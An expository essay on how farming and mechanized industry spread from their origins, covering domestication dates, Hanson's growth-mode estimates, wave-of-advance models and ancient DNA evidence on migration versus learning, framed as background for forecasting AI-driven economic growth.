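# How farming and industry spread from a few regions to the world, and what this suggests about AI

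## Where farming and industry began, and how their spread is measured

For most of their history, humans lived by hunting animals and gathering wild plants. Farming and mechanized industry later changed how many people the world could feed and how much each person could have. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, separately in several regions across most continents. Mechanized industry began in one country, Britain, in the later eighteenth century. Nearly everyone else got farming or industry from outside, through migrants, neighbours, traders, hired engineers or conquerors. Archaeologists, geneticists and economists have collected a good deal of evidence on how long the others waited and what they lost by waiting, but its quality is very uneven.

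### The regions where farming began

Domestication is the process by which a population of plants or animals adapts, over many generations, to living with people. A wild cereal drops its ripe seeds to the ground, for example, while a domesticated one holds them on the stalk until somebody harvests it. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, count at least 11 regions where domestication began independently, and they mention several further candidates. They pick out two periods: from about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago, as the last ice age gave way to the present warm period, and from 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. The best-known regions are these:

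- In the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the eastern Mediterranean coast to Mesopotamia, people grew barley, wheat, lentils and peas nearly 11,000 years ago, by the dating in *Brazilian and Mexican experiences in the study of incipient domestication*. They kept sheep, goats, cattle and pigs by about 10,000 years ago, according to a map in W. W. Norton's *The Global Agricultural Revolution*, a textbook chapter. Larson and colleagues find no other region that domesticated livestock so early.
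- In the Yangtze basin of central China the crop was rice. Zheng, Crawford and colleagues (2016), in *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice*, describe partly domesticated grains from 9,000 to 8,400 years ago.
- Farmers in the Yellow River basin, further north, grew two kinds of millet, from about 7,500 years ago on the Norton map.
- The New Guinea highlands had taro about 10,000 years ago and bananas about 7,000 years ago, as *Health Challenges of the Pacific Region* reports.
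- Mesoamerica (Mexico and its southern neighbours) had squash about 10,000 years ago. Maize followed about 9,000 years ago, from a wild grass called teosinte, in the account of *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication*.
- In the Andes people domesticated the potato somewhere between 10,000 and 7,000 years ago, and also quinoa, llamas and guinea pigs.
- Eastern North America started late, with squash about 5,000 years ago on the Norton map. By 3,800 years ago its farmers also had sunflower, little barley and a goosefoot grown for its seeds, according to *Prehistoric Plant Exploitation and Domestication*.
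- In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, farmers grew sorghum and pearl millet between 5,000 and 4,000 years ago.

These dates are uncertain, partly because old seeds rarely survive and partly because domestication was slow. Larson and colleagues estimate that the seed-holding trait took some 2,000 to 4,000 years to become universal in wheat, barley and rice, and people had sown wild-looking plants for centuries before that. One archaeologist may therefore date farming from the first sowing and another from the first altered seeds. For rice, estimates differ by more than 2,000 years. Zheng and colleagues see selection for seed-holding under way more than 8,400 years ago, whereas Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling domestication*, date the start of rice's adaptation to farmed land to around 6,000 years ago. They also date the comparable change in the northern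 millets to about 6,500 years ago, a thousand years after the textbook date. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies feed themselves, notes that new finds keep moving the earliest known cultivation further back, into the ice age.

Specialists also disagree about whether certain regions belong on the list. The Ethiopian highlands have their own crops, including the cereal t'ef, finger millet, coffee and the banana-like enset. But *The genomics of t'ef and finger millet domestication and spread* describes competing models in which food production came to the highlands from Egypt, Sudan or southern Arabia. Southern India is a similar case. *Environmental effects on the spread of the Neolithic crop package* classes several early sites there as settlements of herders who domesticated local plants, which leaves open where the herders got the idea. Larson and colleagues call domestication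 "secondary" when people took up local species after contact with farmers elsewhere, but they concede that the evidence often does not distinguish this from an independent start.

The distinction is important for measuring spread. Eastern North America began farming some 6,000 years after the Fertile Crescent, but it did so independently, so the gap is not a delay in transmission. If Ethiopian farming came from the Nile, however, the gap between those two regions is such a delay.

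Industry is easier to date than farming. British manufacturers were spinning cotton by machine, smelting iron with coke and running steam engines before 1800, and no other country mechanized its industry without drawing on British machines, skills or examples. Industry therefore has a single origin, and historians can measure how long after Britain every other country started.

### Growth modes and doubling times

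A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate. The three usually listed are foraging, farming and industry. The doubling time is how long an economy or a population takes to double at its current growth rate. For steady growth at a yearly rate g, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g). This is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, so an economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years.

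The most cited estimates come from the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product (the total value of everything the world produces) over the past two million years. Most of the 54 came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had calculated the output of distant periods from their population by assuming that income per head stayed near subsistence. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures, which were based on speculations published in 1960, with two population estimates that rest largely on genetic evidence: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and about half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BC.

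He then tried two ways of joining the modes together. One simply adds several exponential curves, as if the old and the new economy grew side by side without touching. The other uses a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, and a sets how abruptly the new replaces the old. With a = 1 the formula is plain addition. The switch to the faster mode is sudden when a is large and very slow when a is near zero. Hanson's best fit had a = 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry.

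| Mode | Doubling time, added curves | Doubling time, CES | When the mode becomes the largest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4700 BC (added), 4856 BC (CES) |
| Unnamed middle term | 58 years | none | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 1903 (added), 2020 (CES) |

A doubling time of 900 years corresponds to growth of less than 0.1% a year, 15 years to 4.7%, and 6.3 years to 11.6%.

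Both columns come from the same data, so their close agreement for foraging and farming does not show that they are accurate. The foraging figure is little more than a length of time divided by a number of doublings. In a popular essay that Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, Hanson gave the human population as 10,000 people two million years ago and four million people 10,000 years ago. That is between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years. The average would be the same if the population had stood still for long stretches and then jumped. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson called the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". His paper had found the change to farming much sharper than the change to industry, but in the same post he expected the two to have been about equally smooth, so the data evidently do not settle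 how sharp the change to farming was.

The records for industry are far better, but the two models' estimates of its doubling time differ by more than a factor of two. Hanson preferred the CES version, in which the world is still partway through a slow transition to a six-year doubling time. Growth since then gives that version little support. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay that also draws on De Long's figures, puts the doubling of world output that ended in 1975 at 15 years, the one that ended in 1995 at 20, and the latest at more than 20. About 15 to 20 years is the safer figure for the industrial mode. We should also expect these data to show a slow transition whatever the true growth rate of industry, because world output combines countries that industrialized early, countries that did so late and countries that have hardly begun. Part of what looks like gradual acceleration is therefore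 industry reaching more places.

Some researchers doubt that there were distinct modes. They see superexponential growth, in which the growth rate rises over time because more people have more ideas and more ideas support more people. In the *Hyperbolic growth* series, the first doubling after the year 0 took 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100 and 40. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, also takes this approach. Hanson tested a simple curve of this kind and found an average error of 10%, against less than 2% for his own models, though his have more adjustable numbers. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, finds continuous acceleration a reasonable but ambiguous fit and says the truth may be a mixture. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay on this dispute,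 a commenter who had developed a rival growth model wrote that with data this bad, fancy mathematics may add little to verbal argument. That seems right for the period before about 1500. On either view, doublings took centuries under farming and decades under industry.

### What it means for a new way of producing to spread

When people say that farming or industry "reached" a place, they may mean that somebody there first used it, that most people there came to depend on it, or that incomes or population rose as a result. The choice of meaning can change the date by thousands of years, even on the lower Yangtze, where rice farming did not have to arrive from elsewhere. Rice with the first marks of cultivation appears there 9,000 to 8,400 years ago. *Barnyard grasses were processed with rice around 10000 years ago* reports that economies built on rice were fully in place only between 6,500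 and 6,000 years ago. Until then, people also ate wild grasses, acorns and water chestnuts. *A Journey to the West*, on the dispersal of rice, dates the heavier reliance on it to within the past 5,000 years. Gillis and colleagues report that villages across East Asia had become denser by about 5,000 years ago, and link the change to a diet richer in grain.

Hanson's model has the same gap. A new mode can be a small, fast-growing part of the economy for a long time before it noticeably affects total output. In his reading of the archaeological record, populations living on domesticated food grew for several millennia before farming made up most of world product, around 4900 BC.

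The diffusion lag is the time from when a new way of producing begins in its place of origin to when it begins in another place. For example, *Advances in Genomics Approaches* dates the domestication of maize in Mexico to about 9,000 years ago and its arrival in South America to about 6,500 years ago, a diffusion lag of about 2,500 years. Archaeologists often convert such lags into a front speed, the kilometres per year by which the edge of the farming area advanced. For a single invention, such as the telephone, economists use the term adoption lag for the time from its invention to its first use in a given country. The lag ratio is the diffusion lag divided by the doubling time of the new growth mode, and it measures how much early starters could grow before others began.

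A frontier economy already uses the most productive methods known, as Britain did in 1800. It can grow faster only by finding better methods, while other economies can also copy existing ones. A first-mover gain is the rise in a group's share of world population, output or power that comes from entering a new growth mode early. A group can grow richer and still lose share if others grow faster.

People who forecast AI study these cases because some of them expect AI to begin another growth mode, and they want to know whether it would begin with one developer or one country and how long everyone else would have to wait. Hanson noted that if the next change resembled the earlier ones, the world economy would double in one to three weeks, though in a later revision of the paper Hanson (2000) wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced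 AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined the milder possibility of growth above 30% a year by 2100, which means doubling in under three years. Most of this work concerns how fast total world output would grow. The research group AI Impacts records a proposal by the forecaster Paul Christiano to call an AI takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. That definition doesn't depend on how many countries share in the growth. Finney, when he passed on Hanson's essay, raised a question more relevant to how long others would wait. Hanson had argued elsewhere that the world economy needs a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer, and Finney asked how that could fit with a sudden jump to a faster mode.

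## How migrating farmers carried agriculture across Europe

The crops and livestock of the Fertile Crescent reached Europe through Anatolia, and researchers have argued for decades about who brought them. In demic diffusion, farmers have more children than the land around them can feed, so some of the children settle further out, and farming spreads as the farming population grows. In cultural diffusion, foragers learn to farm from neighboring farmers, and foragers further away then learn from them. Demic diffusion changes a region's ancestry as well as its economy, while cultural diffusion leaves the same families on the land. The difference affects how fast a new way of producing can spread and who gains from it. The pace of demic diffusion depends on births and short moves, and the people who already lived in the region may gain little from the change.

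Few researchers now argue that farming spread across Europe only through migration or only through cultural diffusion, and they do not all distinguish the two in the same way. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion*, a study of Scandinavia, counts children born to couples of farmers and foragers as cultural diffusion, along with learning, because both bring foragers into farming communities.

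### The wave of advance

In 1971 the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza made the first measurement of the front speed. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, describe how they did it. They took radiocarbon dates from 53 early farming sites in Europe, plotted them against distance from several possible starting points in the Near East, and found an average advance of about 1 km a year. They accepted that learning, migration or both could have produced this figure. But they also showed that migration alone might be enough, using a model from population biology called the wave of advance:

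∂p/∂t = D(∂²p/∂x² + ∂²p/∂y²) + ap(1 − p/pₘₐₓ)

Here p is the number of farmers per square kilometre, and the left-hand side is how fast p changes at a given place. The term with D covers people moving in and out. The last term is births minus deaths. When land is plentiful, the population grows at rate a, and it stops growing when p reaches pₘₐₓ, the most the land can support.

The speed follows from what happens at the thin outer edge. Suppose the density of farmers ahead of the front falls off with distance as e^(−kx). They are too few to crowd each other, so they grow at the full rate a. This profile can move forward at speed v without changing shape only if kv = a + Dk², which means v = a/k + Dk. The smallest possible value, at k = √(a/D), is

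v = 2√(aD)

and a population that starts out confined to one area settles down to this minimum. The limit pₘₐₓ has dropped out, so the speed does not depend on how many farmers the land eventually holds.

The formula assumes that people move continuously. A farming family is more likely to move about once a generation, because children stay with their parents until they can start a household. Fort and Méndez (1999), in *Time-Delayed Theory of the Neolithic Transition in Europe*, allowed for this delay and obtained

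v = 2√(aD) / (1 + aT/2)

where T is the time between moves. They also pointed out that D is the mean squared distance of a move divided by 4T. Earlier work had left out the 4, which doubled the predicted speed.

No one recorded how fast prehistoric farmers multiplied or how far they moved, so the inputs come from later peoples. Two populations that settled empty land grew at first by about 3.2% a year. Observations of Ethiopian shifting farmers and Aboriginal Australians gave a mean squared displacement of about 1,544 square km per generation, which corresponds to a typical move of 39 km. With T = 25 years, D is 1,544 / (4 × 25), or 15.4 square km a year. The uncorrected speed is then 2√(0.032 × 15.4) = 1.4 km a year. The correction divides this by 1 + (0.032 × 25)/2 = 1.4, giving 1.0 km a year. Fort and Méndez used 3% growth and 1,700 square km, and got 1.43 km a year before the correction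 and 1.04 after it.

A population growing by 3.2% a year doubles in about 22 years, whereas Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming. Only families at the frontier, with unclaimed land ahead of them, could grow that fast. Behind the frontier, the land filled up and growth slowed.

The measured speed has held up fairly well. Pinhasi and colleagues used 735 sites, including late ones in the Alps and Scandinavia that the 1971 study had left out, and found a speed of 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. Distance from the Near East and date of arrival were closely correlated (above 0.8), so a steady advance describes the spread well at the scale of the continent. They also put the full range of plausible inputs into the corrected formula and got 0.6 to 1.1 km a year. This agrees well with the measured speed, but the upper end of the predicted range is nearly twice the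 lower end, so the prediction was not very likely to fail.

### Dates, routes and halts

Farmers entered Europe by two main routes, one along the northern shore of the Mediterranean and one through the Balkans and up the Danube. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) lists dated skeletons of farmers along the Danube route. Farmers were certainly present in each place by the date given, but the first may have arrived somewhat earlier. The last row gives the general date for northern Europe from *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition across different regions* (Fort, 2015).

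| Place | Farmers present by (years ago) |
|---|---|
| Boncuklu, central Anatolia | 10,100 |
| Aktopraklık, north-west Anatolia | 8,400 |
| Nea Nikomedeia, northern Greece | 8,100 |
| Lepenski Vir, on the Danube in Serbia | 8,000 |
| Asparn-Schletz and Kleinhadersdorf, Austria | 7,500 |
| Herxheim, south-west Germany | 7,000 |
| Northern Europe | 5,500 |

Britain and Scandinavia were at the far end of the spread. Pinhasi and colleagues estimate that farming took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to reach north-west Europe. *Interbreeding between farmers and hunter-gatherers along the inland and Mediterranean routes* (2024) dates the end of the spread to about 4000 BC, about 500 years earlier than Fort's round figure.

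Farming spread at an average of 1 km a year, but with fast stretches and long stops. Farmers covered the roughly 1,900 km from Aktopraklık to Herxheim in about 1,400 years, or 1.4 km a year. The Linear Pottery culture accounts for part of that stretch. *Mitochondrial haplogroup N1a phylogeography, with implication to the origin of European farmers* dates its start in Hungary and Slovakia to about 7,500 years ago and describes its rapid spread from there to the Paris Basin and Ukraine. The remaining 650 km or so from Herxheim to southern Denmark took about another 1,500 years. *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions*, which maps 902 early farming dates, shows the same slowing towards the Atlantic coast. Proposed causes include a colder, wetter climate that was poorly suited to Near Eastern crops, and denser populations of foragers who already occupied the land.

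Farmers on the Mediterranean route moved further at a time, presumably by boat. Estimates of how much faster they spread differ widely. Fort (2024) gives speeds of 1.6 km a year for the Mediterranean route and 0.9 km for the inland one. An older estimate, which later modellers have used, is that farmers spread ten times as fast along the Mediterranean coast as elsewhere, and five times as fast along the Danube and Rhine. There were halts on the sea route too. People had brought crops and animals to Cyprus by about 8200 BC, but farming took almost 1,000 more years to reach Crete, the next large island to the west. Anatolian obsidian (volcanic glass for making tools) at the Cypriot sites shows that people regularly crossed the sea, and Pinhasi and colleagues call the delay a puzzle.

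### Why speed does not settle the argument

The usual measure of how much learning contributed is the cultural effect, the share of the front speed that is due to foragers learning to farm:

cultural effect = (front speed − speed from migration alone) / front speed

If the front moved at 1.0 km a year and migration alone would have produced 0.8, the cultural effect is 20%. But nobody can measure the speed that migration alone would have produced, so it has to be calculated from the wave-of-advance formula, using borrowed growth rates and distances. Within the ranges in the 2005 study, learning could have contributed nothing (if migration alone gave 1.1 km a year and the front moved at 1.1) or more than half (if migration gave 0.6 and the front moved at 1.3). Published estimates based on speed have run from zero to about 40%.

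Researchers even disagree about whether a slow spread points to migration or to learning. Pinhasi and colleagues took it as evidence for migration, because ideas should travel faster than families. Pottery, for instance, did spread faster than farming. Ten years later Fort, who had worked on that study, compared a map of local speeds with the speeds that migration, learning and mixtures of the two would produce. He concluded that farmers had migrated into the Balkans and central Europe, but that foragers had learned to farm in northern Europe, where the front was slow, and in the Alps and west of the Black Sea. If a slow spread can support either explanation, we need another kind of evidence to decide between them.

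Studies of DNA from living Europeans disagreed about how much of their ancestry came from Near Eastern farmers. Some early studies put the share at around 20%, but a reanalysis of one of the datasets, on Y chromosomes, raised it to between 50% and 65%. DNA from prehistoric skeletons is more direct evidence, because researchers can compare a region's first farmers with the foragers who preceded them. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* estimates that Anatolian farmers contributed between about 40% and 98% of the ancestry of Neolithic Europeans, depending on the group.

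### Fitting one model to speed and ancestry

LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, looked for the amount of learning that would fit both the dates and the DNA. They began with three equations for a strip of land 3,000 km long, one each for farmers descended from farmers, farmers descended from foragers, and foragers. In each equation the number of people at a place changes through random movement and through growth up to the limit of the land, which is twenty times higher for farmers. Learning moves people out of the forager group and into the group of farmers with forager ancestry. Its strength depends on a learning rate, which at the leading edge, where farmers are still rare, is the number of foragers that each farmer converts in a given time. (A second parameter, for whether foragers prefer to copy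 farmers or other foragers, mattered only through its ratio to the learning rate, so they fixed it at the neutral value.)

The model starts with farmers in the first 200 km and runs for 100 generations. At a learning rate of 0.1 per generation, or about 0.4% a year, less than half of the final ancestry comes from the original farmers. LaPolice and colleagues estimate the real share at more than 75% across Europe, so even this learning rate is too high.

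To get an estimate rather than a ceiling, they wrote an agent-based simulation, a program that follows individual people. Each simulated person has a place on the map, an age, a way of life and a chromosome with markers showing which parts of it came from the first farmers. Every year the program does four things:

- It moves each person a random distance. Moves with a typical size of 5 km in each direction reproduced the known front speed of about 1 km a year.
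- It pairs adults with partners within 10 km, usually from the same group. The child of a farmer and a forager becomes a farmer.
- It turns some foragers into farmers, with a probability equal to the learning rate times the share of farmers within 10 km.
- It removes people according to their age and to how crowded the surrounding 30 km are. Because farmers can live at much higher densities, their arrival raises the death rate of the foragers nearby.

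In these runs, changing the learning rate within a realistic range hardly affected the front speed, but changing the distance people moved had a large effect. This confirms the difficulty with estimates based on speed. Contact between farmers and foragers did, however, affect ancestry. With no learning and no mixed couples, the farmers replaced the foragers completely. With a little of either, farmer ancestry declined with distance from the starting point, and more contact made the decline steeper.

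LaPolice and colleagues compared these slopes with the DNA of 618 Europeans who lived between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago, leaving out anyone with more than 5% ancestry from the later herders of the eastern steppe. Farmer ancestry falls by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 km from central Anatolia. A learning rate of 0.1% a year best reproduced this slope on a map of Europe, meaning that one farmer in 1,000 at the leading edge converted a forager each year. If foragers instead joined only by having children with farmers, people would have had to choose partners from their own group about 98% of the time to produce the same slope. Both explanations fit the ancestry data equally well, because a forager who learns to farm and one who has children with a farmer leave the same genetic trace. Some of each probably happened, so 0.1% a year is probably an upper limit on learning, and about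 2% is probably an upper limit on how often people chose partners from the other group.

At a learning rate of 0.1% a year, learning from farmers accounted for about 0.5% of the speed at which agriculture spread. Over a spread lasting 3,000 years, this would have brought agriculture to the far end of Europe about 15 years sooner than migration alone.

The result held up in most of their tests. They made mountains impassable in the model, let people spread ten times as fast along the Mediterranean and five times as fast along the Danube and Rhine, used a different table of ages at death, and fitted northern and southern Europe separately. The estimates stayed between about 0.07% and 0.13% a year. This range reflects the uncertainty better than the published confidence intervals of one or two per cent either side, which assume that each version of the model is correct. Studies of single genetic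 lineages support this result. *The ancient cline of haplogroup K* (Isern, Fort and de Rioja, 2017) traced a maternal lineage that the foragers lacked through 513 Neolithic individuals, and concluded that about 98% of farmers neither had children with foragers nor taught them to farm. Fort (2025) estimates that about 3.5% of early farmers had children with a forager, with a range of 1% to 8%.

The model's weakest inputs are still the distances people moved, for which there is no prehistoric evidence. "Learning" in this model means only that a forager became a farmer, and the reason could as easily have been hunger, debt or force as curiosity.

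### Migration that leaves ancestry in place

One result of the same simulations also matters outside Europe. When LaPolice and colleagues raised the learning rate to between 0.5% and 10% a year, the original farmers' ancestry no longer spread across the map. Yet learning still accounted for less than half of the speed at which farming advanced, so by the usual measure farming spread mainly through migration (demic diffusion).

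This happens because small additions at the front compound. The people who settle each new area are mostly children of those who settled the last one, so if every wave takes in a few local foragers, the original farmers' share of the settlers' ancestry shrinks at each step. Suppose newly recruited foragers make up 5% of the settlers at every stage. After 14 stages, the original farmers' share is 0.95¹⁴, or just under half. The front keeps nearly the same speed, because it still advances almost entirely through births and movement.

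Geneticists have often taken unchanged ancestry as a sign that ideas spread without people migrating. They interpreted the spread of farming within south-west Asia this way, and also the early spread of Bell Beaker culture between Iberia and central Europe about 4,800 years ago. These results make that inference unsafe in both cases, though they do not show that migrants were responsible. The argument that migrants brought farming to Europe is stronger because ancestry there did change, which would not have happened if local people had learned farming on a substantial scale.

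### Long jumps and slow mixing on the Danube route

Tsoupas and colleagues studied the inland route more closely, using 67 high-quality genomes, 16 from foragers and 51 from farmers, from sites between Anatolia and Germany. They divided the map into 100 km squares, gave each square a forager and a farmer population, and ran the model millions of times with different values for movement, population size, competition and mixing. They first rejected about 96% of the runs because these did not have foragers and farmers alive in the places and periods where archaeologists had found them. From the rest, they kept the runs whose simulated DNA came closest to the real DNA and used them to estimate the likely values, a method called approximate Bayesian computation.

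In the best-fitting of six scenarios (probability 0.77), mixing began at zero when farmers reached a place and then rose locally for a time. It rose to about 5%, and at most 10%, of contacts between the groups. The rise lasted around 1,750 years on average, though anything from 50 to 3,400 years was compatible with the data. An earlier study of maternal DNA, *Ancient mitochondrial diversity reveals population homogeneity in Neolithic Greece*, also found that mixing increased over time on this route. LaPolice and colleagues likewise estimated a lower learning rate from the oldest skeletons (0.07% a year) than from the youngest (0.13%). Contact at the moving front was therefore probably even rarer than their overall figure implies.

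Tsoupas and colleagues also estimate that farmers were about five times as numerous as foragers, with a range of three to seven. This ratio compares effective population sizes, meaning the number of breeding people who would account for the genetic diversity, and the ratio of actual headcounts may have been different. The estimate is well below the ratio of twenty that LaPolice and colleagues assumed. The genomes may have had little influence on it, because the model allowed 270 to 450 gene copies per square for foragers and 1,200 to 2,400 for farmers, and the midpoints of those ranges already give a ratio of five.

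The share of farmers' migrations that were long jumps is also uncertain. The best estimate is about 2%, but the model only allowed values from 0 to 2.5%, and the data were compatible with nearly all of that range. The evidence that long jumps occurred is stronger. The model set their average length at 800 km. Without them, only 0.03% of runs got farmers to the right places in time, and jumps averaging 300 km did not reproduce the genetic pattern. Most farmers moved a short distance, but a few went much farther and started new settlements well ahead of the rest.

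In a statement from the University of Geneva (2025), Tsoupas said that the transition involved prolonged coexistence, without violent confrontation or complete replacement. The model supports coexistence because foragers and farmers in central Europe seem to have competed for only about a fifth of their resources. But the model doesn't include violence, and archaeologists have found massacre sites and mass graves from around 7,000 years ago in the same region. Coexistence could last a long time. The 67 genomes include one from a forager at Blätterhöhle, a cave in western Germany, who lived about 5,700 years ago, more than a thousand years after farmers had settled at Herxheim. In a few places, including the Rhine–Meuse delta, the Maghreb and parts of the Aegean, foragers played a much larger part in the transition.

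## Foragers who took up farming, and its spread outside Europe

In most of Europe, the descendants of Anatolian farmers largely replaced the local foragers. In western Anatolia, north-west Africa and the wetlands around the mouth of the Rhine, foragers took up farming or herding, and much of their ancestry lasted. Ancient DNA studies published since 2023 show in some detail how this happened. The evidence is thinner outside Europe and its neighbours. It shows large migrations in Africa and the Pacific, but in North America maize seems to have passed mostly from one group to the next.

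### Western Anatolia

By about 11,000 years ago, foragers in central Anatolia were living in permanent villages. No great natural barrier separates central Anatolia from western Anatolia, but farming villages did not appear in the west until about 9,000 years ago. *Out-of-Anatolia* (Koptekin, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2025) studied the change to farming with 30 new genomes and several hundred published ones.

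The oldest new genome comes from Girmeler, in the south-west. About 9,700 years ago people there had plastered floors, sickle blades and wheat, much like villagers further east. Yet the person sequenced had no detectable eastern ancestry and was genetically very similar to a forager who had lived in central Anatolia more than 5,000 years earlier. The locals had apparently adopted some of their neighbours' practices without mixing with them, though the genetic evidence from Girmeler is a single poor-quality genome. A better-quality genome from Aktopraklık, in the north-west, shows the same local ancestry as late as 8,600 years ago.

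Most farming villages that spread through the region after 9,000 years ago had mixed populations. Local foragers contributed 28–53% of the villagers' ancestry, and people from central Anatolia or further east contributed the rest. Descendants of such villagers probably then crossed to Greece, where Koptekin and colleagues detected no further mixing with foragers, although their method could have missed a contribution below about 10%. The "Anatolian farmer" ancestry that geneticists trace across Europe therefore seems to come partly from foragers who had joined farming villages before the migration into Europe.

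The same study compared 16 settlements by 58 traits, such as burial customs, house shapes and sources of obsidian. Villages closer together had more similar traits (a correlation of 0.49 between distance and difference). Genetically similar villages did too, but that correlation was weaker (0.26) and disappeared after adjustment for distance. Customs evidently passed between neighbours whether or not they were related. This is weaker evidence about farming itself, because the traits were mainly pots, tools, buildings and graves.

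### North-west Africa

In Morocco, migrants introduced farming and local foragers later took it up. Simões, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant*, sequenced the genomes of nine people, four of them from Kaf Taht el-Ghar, a cave near the Strait of Gibraltar. About 7,400 years ago, people at this site grew cereals, kept livestock and made pottery in the style of Mediterranean Europe. Their ancestry was about 72% Anatolian farmer, 10% European forager and 18% local. The European forager ancestry means their ancestors had come through Europe, most likely Iberia, and not only along the African coast.

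At Ifri n'Amr o'Moussa, in central Morocco, people had barley and similar pottery by about 7,000 years ago, but they descended from foragers who had lived in the region for some 8,000 years. They coexisted with the migrants for at least 300 years. Simões and colleagues concluded that the locals learned from the migrants but received no genes from them, while some locals joined the migrants and passed on their genes there. *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb* (Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found about 5% and 10% European farmer ancestry in two people from Ifri n'Amr o'Moussa, who lived some 200 years after the others studied there. The locals therefore probably did mix with the migrants, but only a little. Herders with Levantine ancestry arrived later, and by about 6,400 years ago they accounted for at least half of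 the ancestry at one site on the Atlantic coast.

Further east, the newcomers had less effect. Lipson and colleagues sequenced nine people from Algeria and Tunisia. At Doukanet el Khoutifa, in Tunisia, a person who lived about 7,000 years ago had 92% local ancestry and 8% European farmer ancestry. Three others, from a later stage of the settlement, still had about 76% local ancestry, with most of the rest from the Levant.

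These people were herders more than farmers. They kept sheep, goats and cattle, but archaeologists have found no domesticated plants at the site. They still ate land snails and made stone tools like those of earlier foragers. Lipson and colleagues suggest that few farmers came because the land was poor for crops. They also suggest that the local population was larger than Morocco's, and that foragers across northern Africa had coped better than those in Europe with a cold spell about 8,200 years ago. These explanations are tentative, and the evidence for a larger population comes from a handful of genomes.

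### The Rhine–Meuse wetlands

Farmers reached the fertile soils just south of the Rhine delta about 7,500 years ago. The land to the north had rivers, peat bogs and dunes with plenty of fish and game. People there began farming roughly 1,300 years later, but still got most of their food from hunting, fishing and gathering. Farming became the main part of their economy only about 5,000 years ago, around the time the plough arrived and some 2,500 years after farmers had settled within a few days' walk.

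In *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 112 people who lived in the wetlands and nearby areas between 8500 and 1700 BC. Among the earliest part-time farmers, a mother and daughter were entirely of forager descent, while others had 37% to 84% forager ancestry. The share then stayed at about 40–50% for some 1,500 years, whereas in most of central and western Europe it had fallen below 30%.

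Most of the farmer ancestry came through women. All 43 men in the comparison had Y chromosomes typical of European foragers, but 50 of 71 people had maternal lineages that came from farmers. Women from farming communities had evidently joined forager ones, and Olalde and colleagues think it plausible that they brought knowledge of farming with them. We cannot tell from DNA what the women taught or whether they came willingly. But the DNA is evidence against the process that LaPolice and colleagues described, in which migrating farmers take in so many locals that their own ancestry fades, because migrating families would have brought farmers' Y chromosomes too.

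This population kept its land through the arrival of farming, but around 2500 BC newcomers with ancestry from the eastern steppe replaced 82–87% of it.

### Migrations across Africa and the Pacific

About 350 million Africans speak one of more than 500 Bantu languages. The first Bantu speakers began to spread from around Cameroon between 6,000 and 4,000 years ago. *Migration and Interaction in a Contact Zone* dates their arrival in different parts of southern Africa to between 2,000 and 1,200 years ago. They brought farming to much of the continent's south. *Assessing the importance of cultural diffusion in the Bantu spread* notes that they apparently took up metalworking on the way, in eastern Africa. The straight-line distance from Cameroon to the south-east coast is about 4,300 km, so they advanced at an average of roughly 1 to 2 km a year.

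Fortes-Lima, Burgarella and colleagues (2023), in *The genetic legacy of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa*, studied 1,526 living Bantu speakers from 147 populations. Genetic diversity fell with distance from Cameroon, as it would if small groups had repeatedly split off and settled further out. In at least 49 of the 67 populations they mapped, 70% or more of the ancestry was west-central African. The rest came mainly from people who already lived nearby, such as rainforest foragers in the Congo basin and Khoe-San in the south. This local share is low in Zambia, Malawi and Mozambique and higher in Angola, Botswana and the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to *High-depth African genomes inform human migration and health*.

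Mixing with local people also happened later in places further from Cameroon. Fortes-Lima and colleagues infer that the expansion moved at a roughly constant rate, but distance explains only about 20% of the variation in their dates, so the expansion could have included long halts and fast stretches. They also warn that several migrations may have followed the same routes, and these migrations are hard to tell apart using DNA from living people.

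The Austronesian expansion was much faster because it went by sea. Farmers from mainland China had settled Taiwan by about 5,000 years ago. Their descendants, who spoke early Austronesian languages, reached the northern Philippines a little over 4,000 years ago, the islands east of New Guinea about 3,300 years ago and Tonga about 2,850 years ago. They covered about 8,500 km in about 1,300 years, or more than 6 km a year, then paused for over a thousand years before settling eastern Polynesia.

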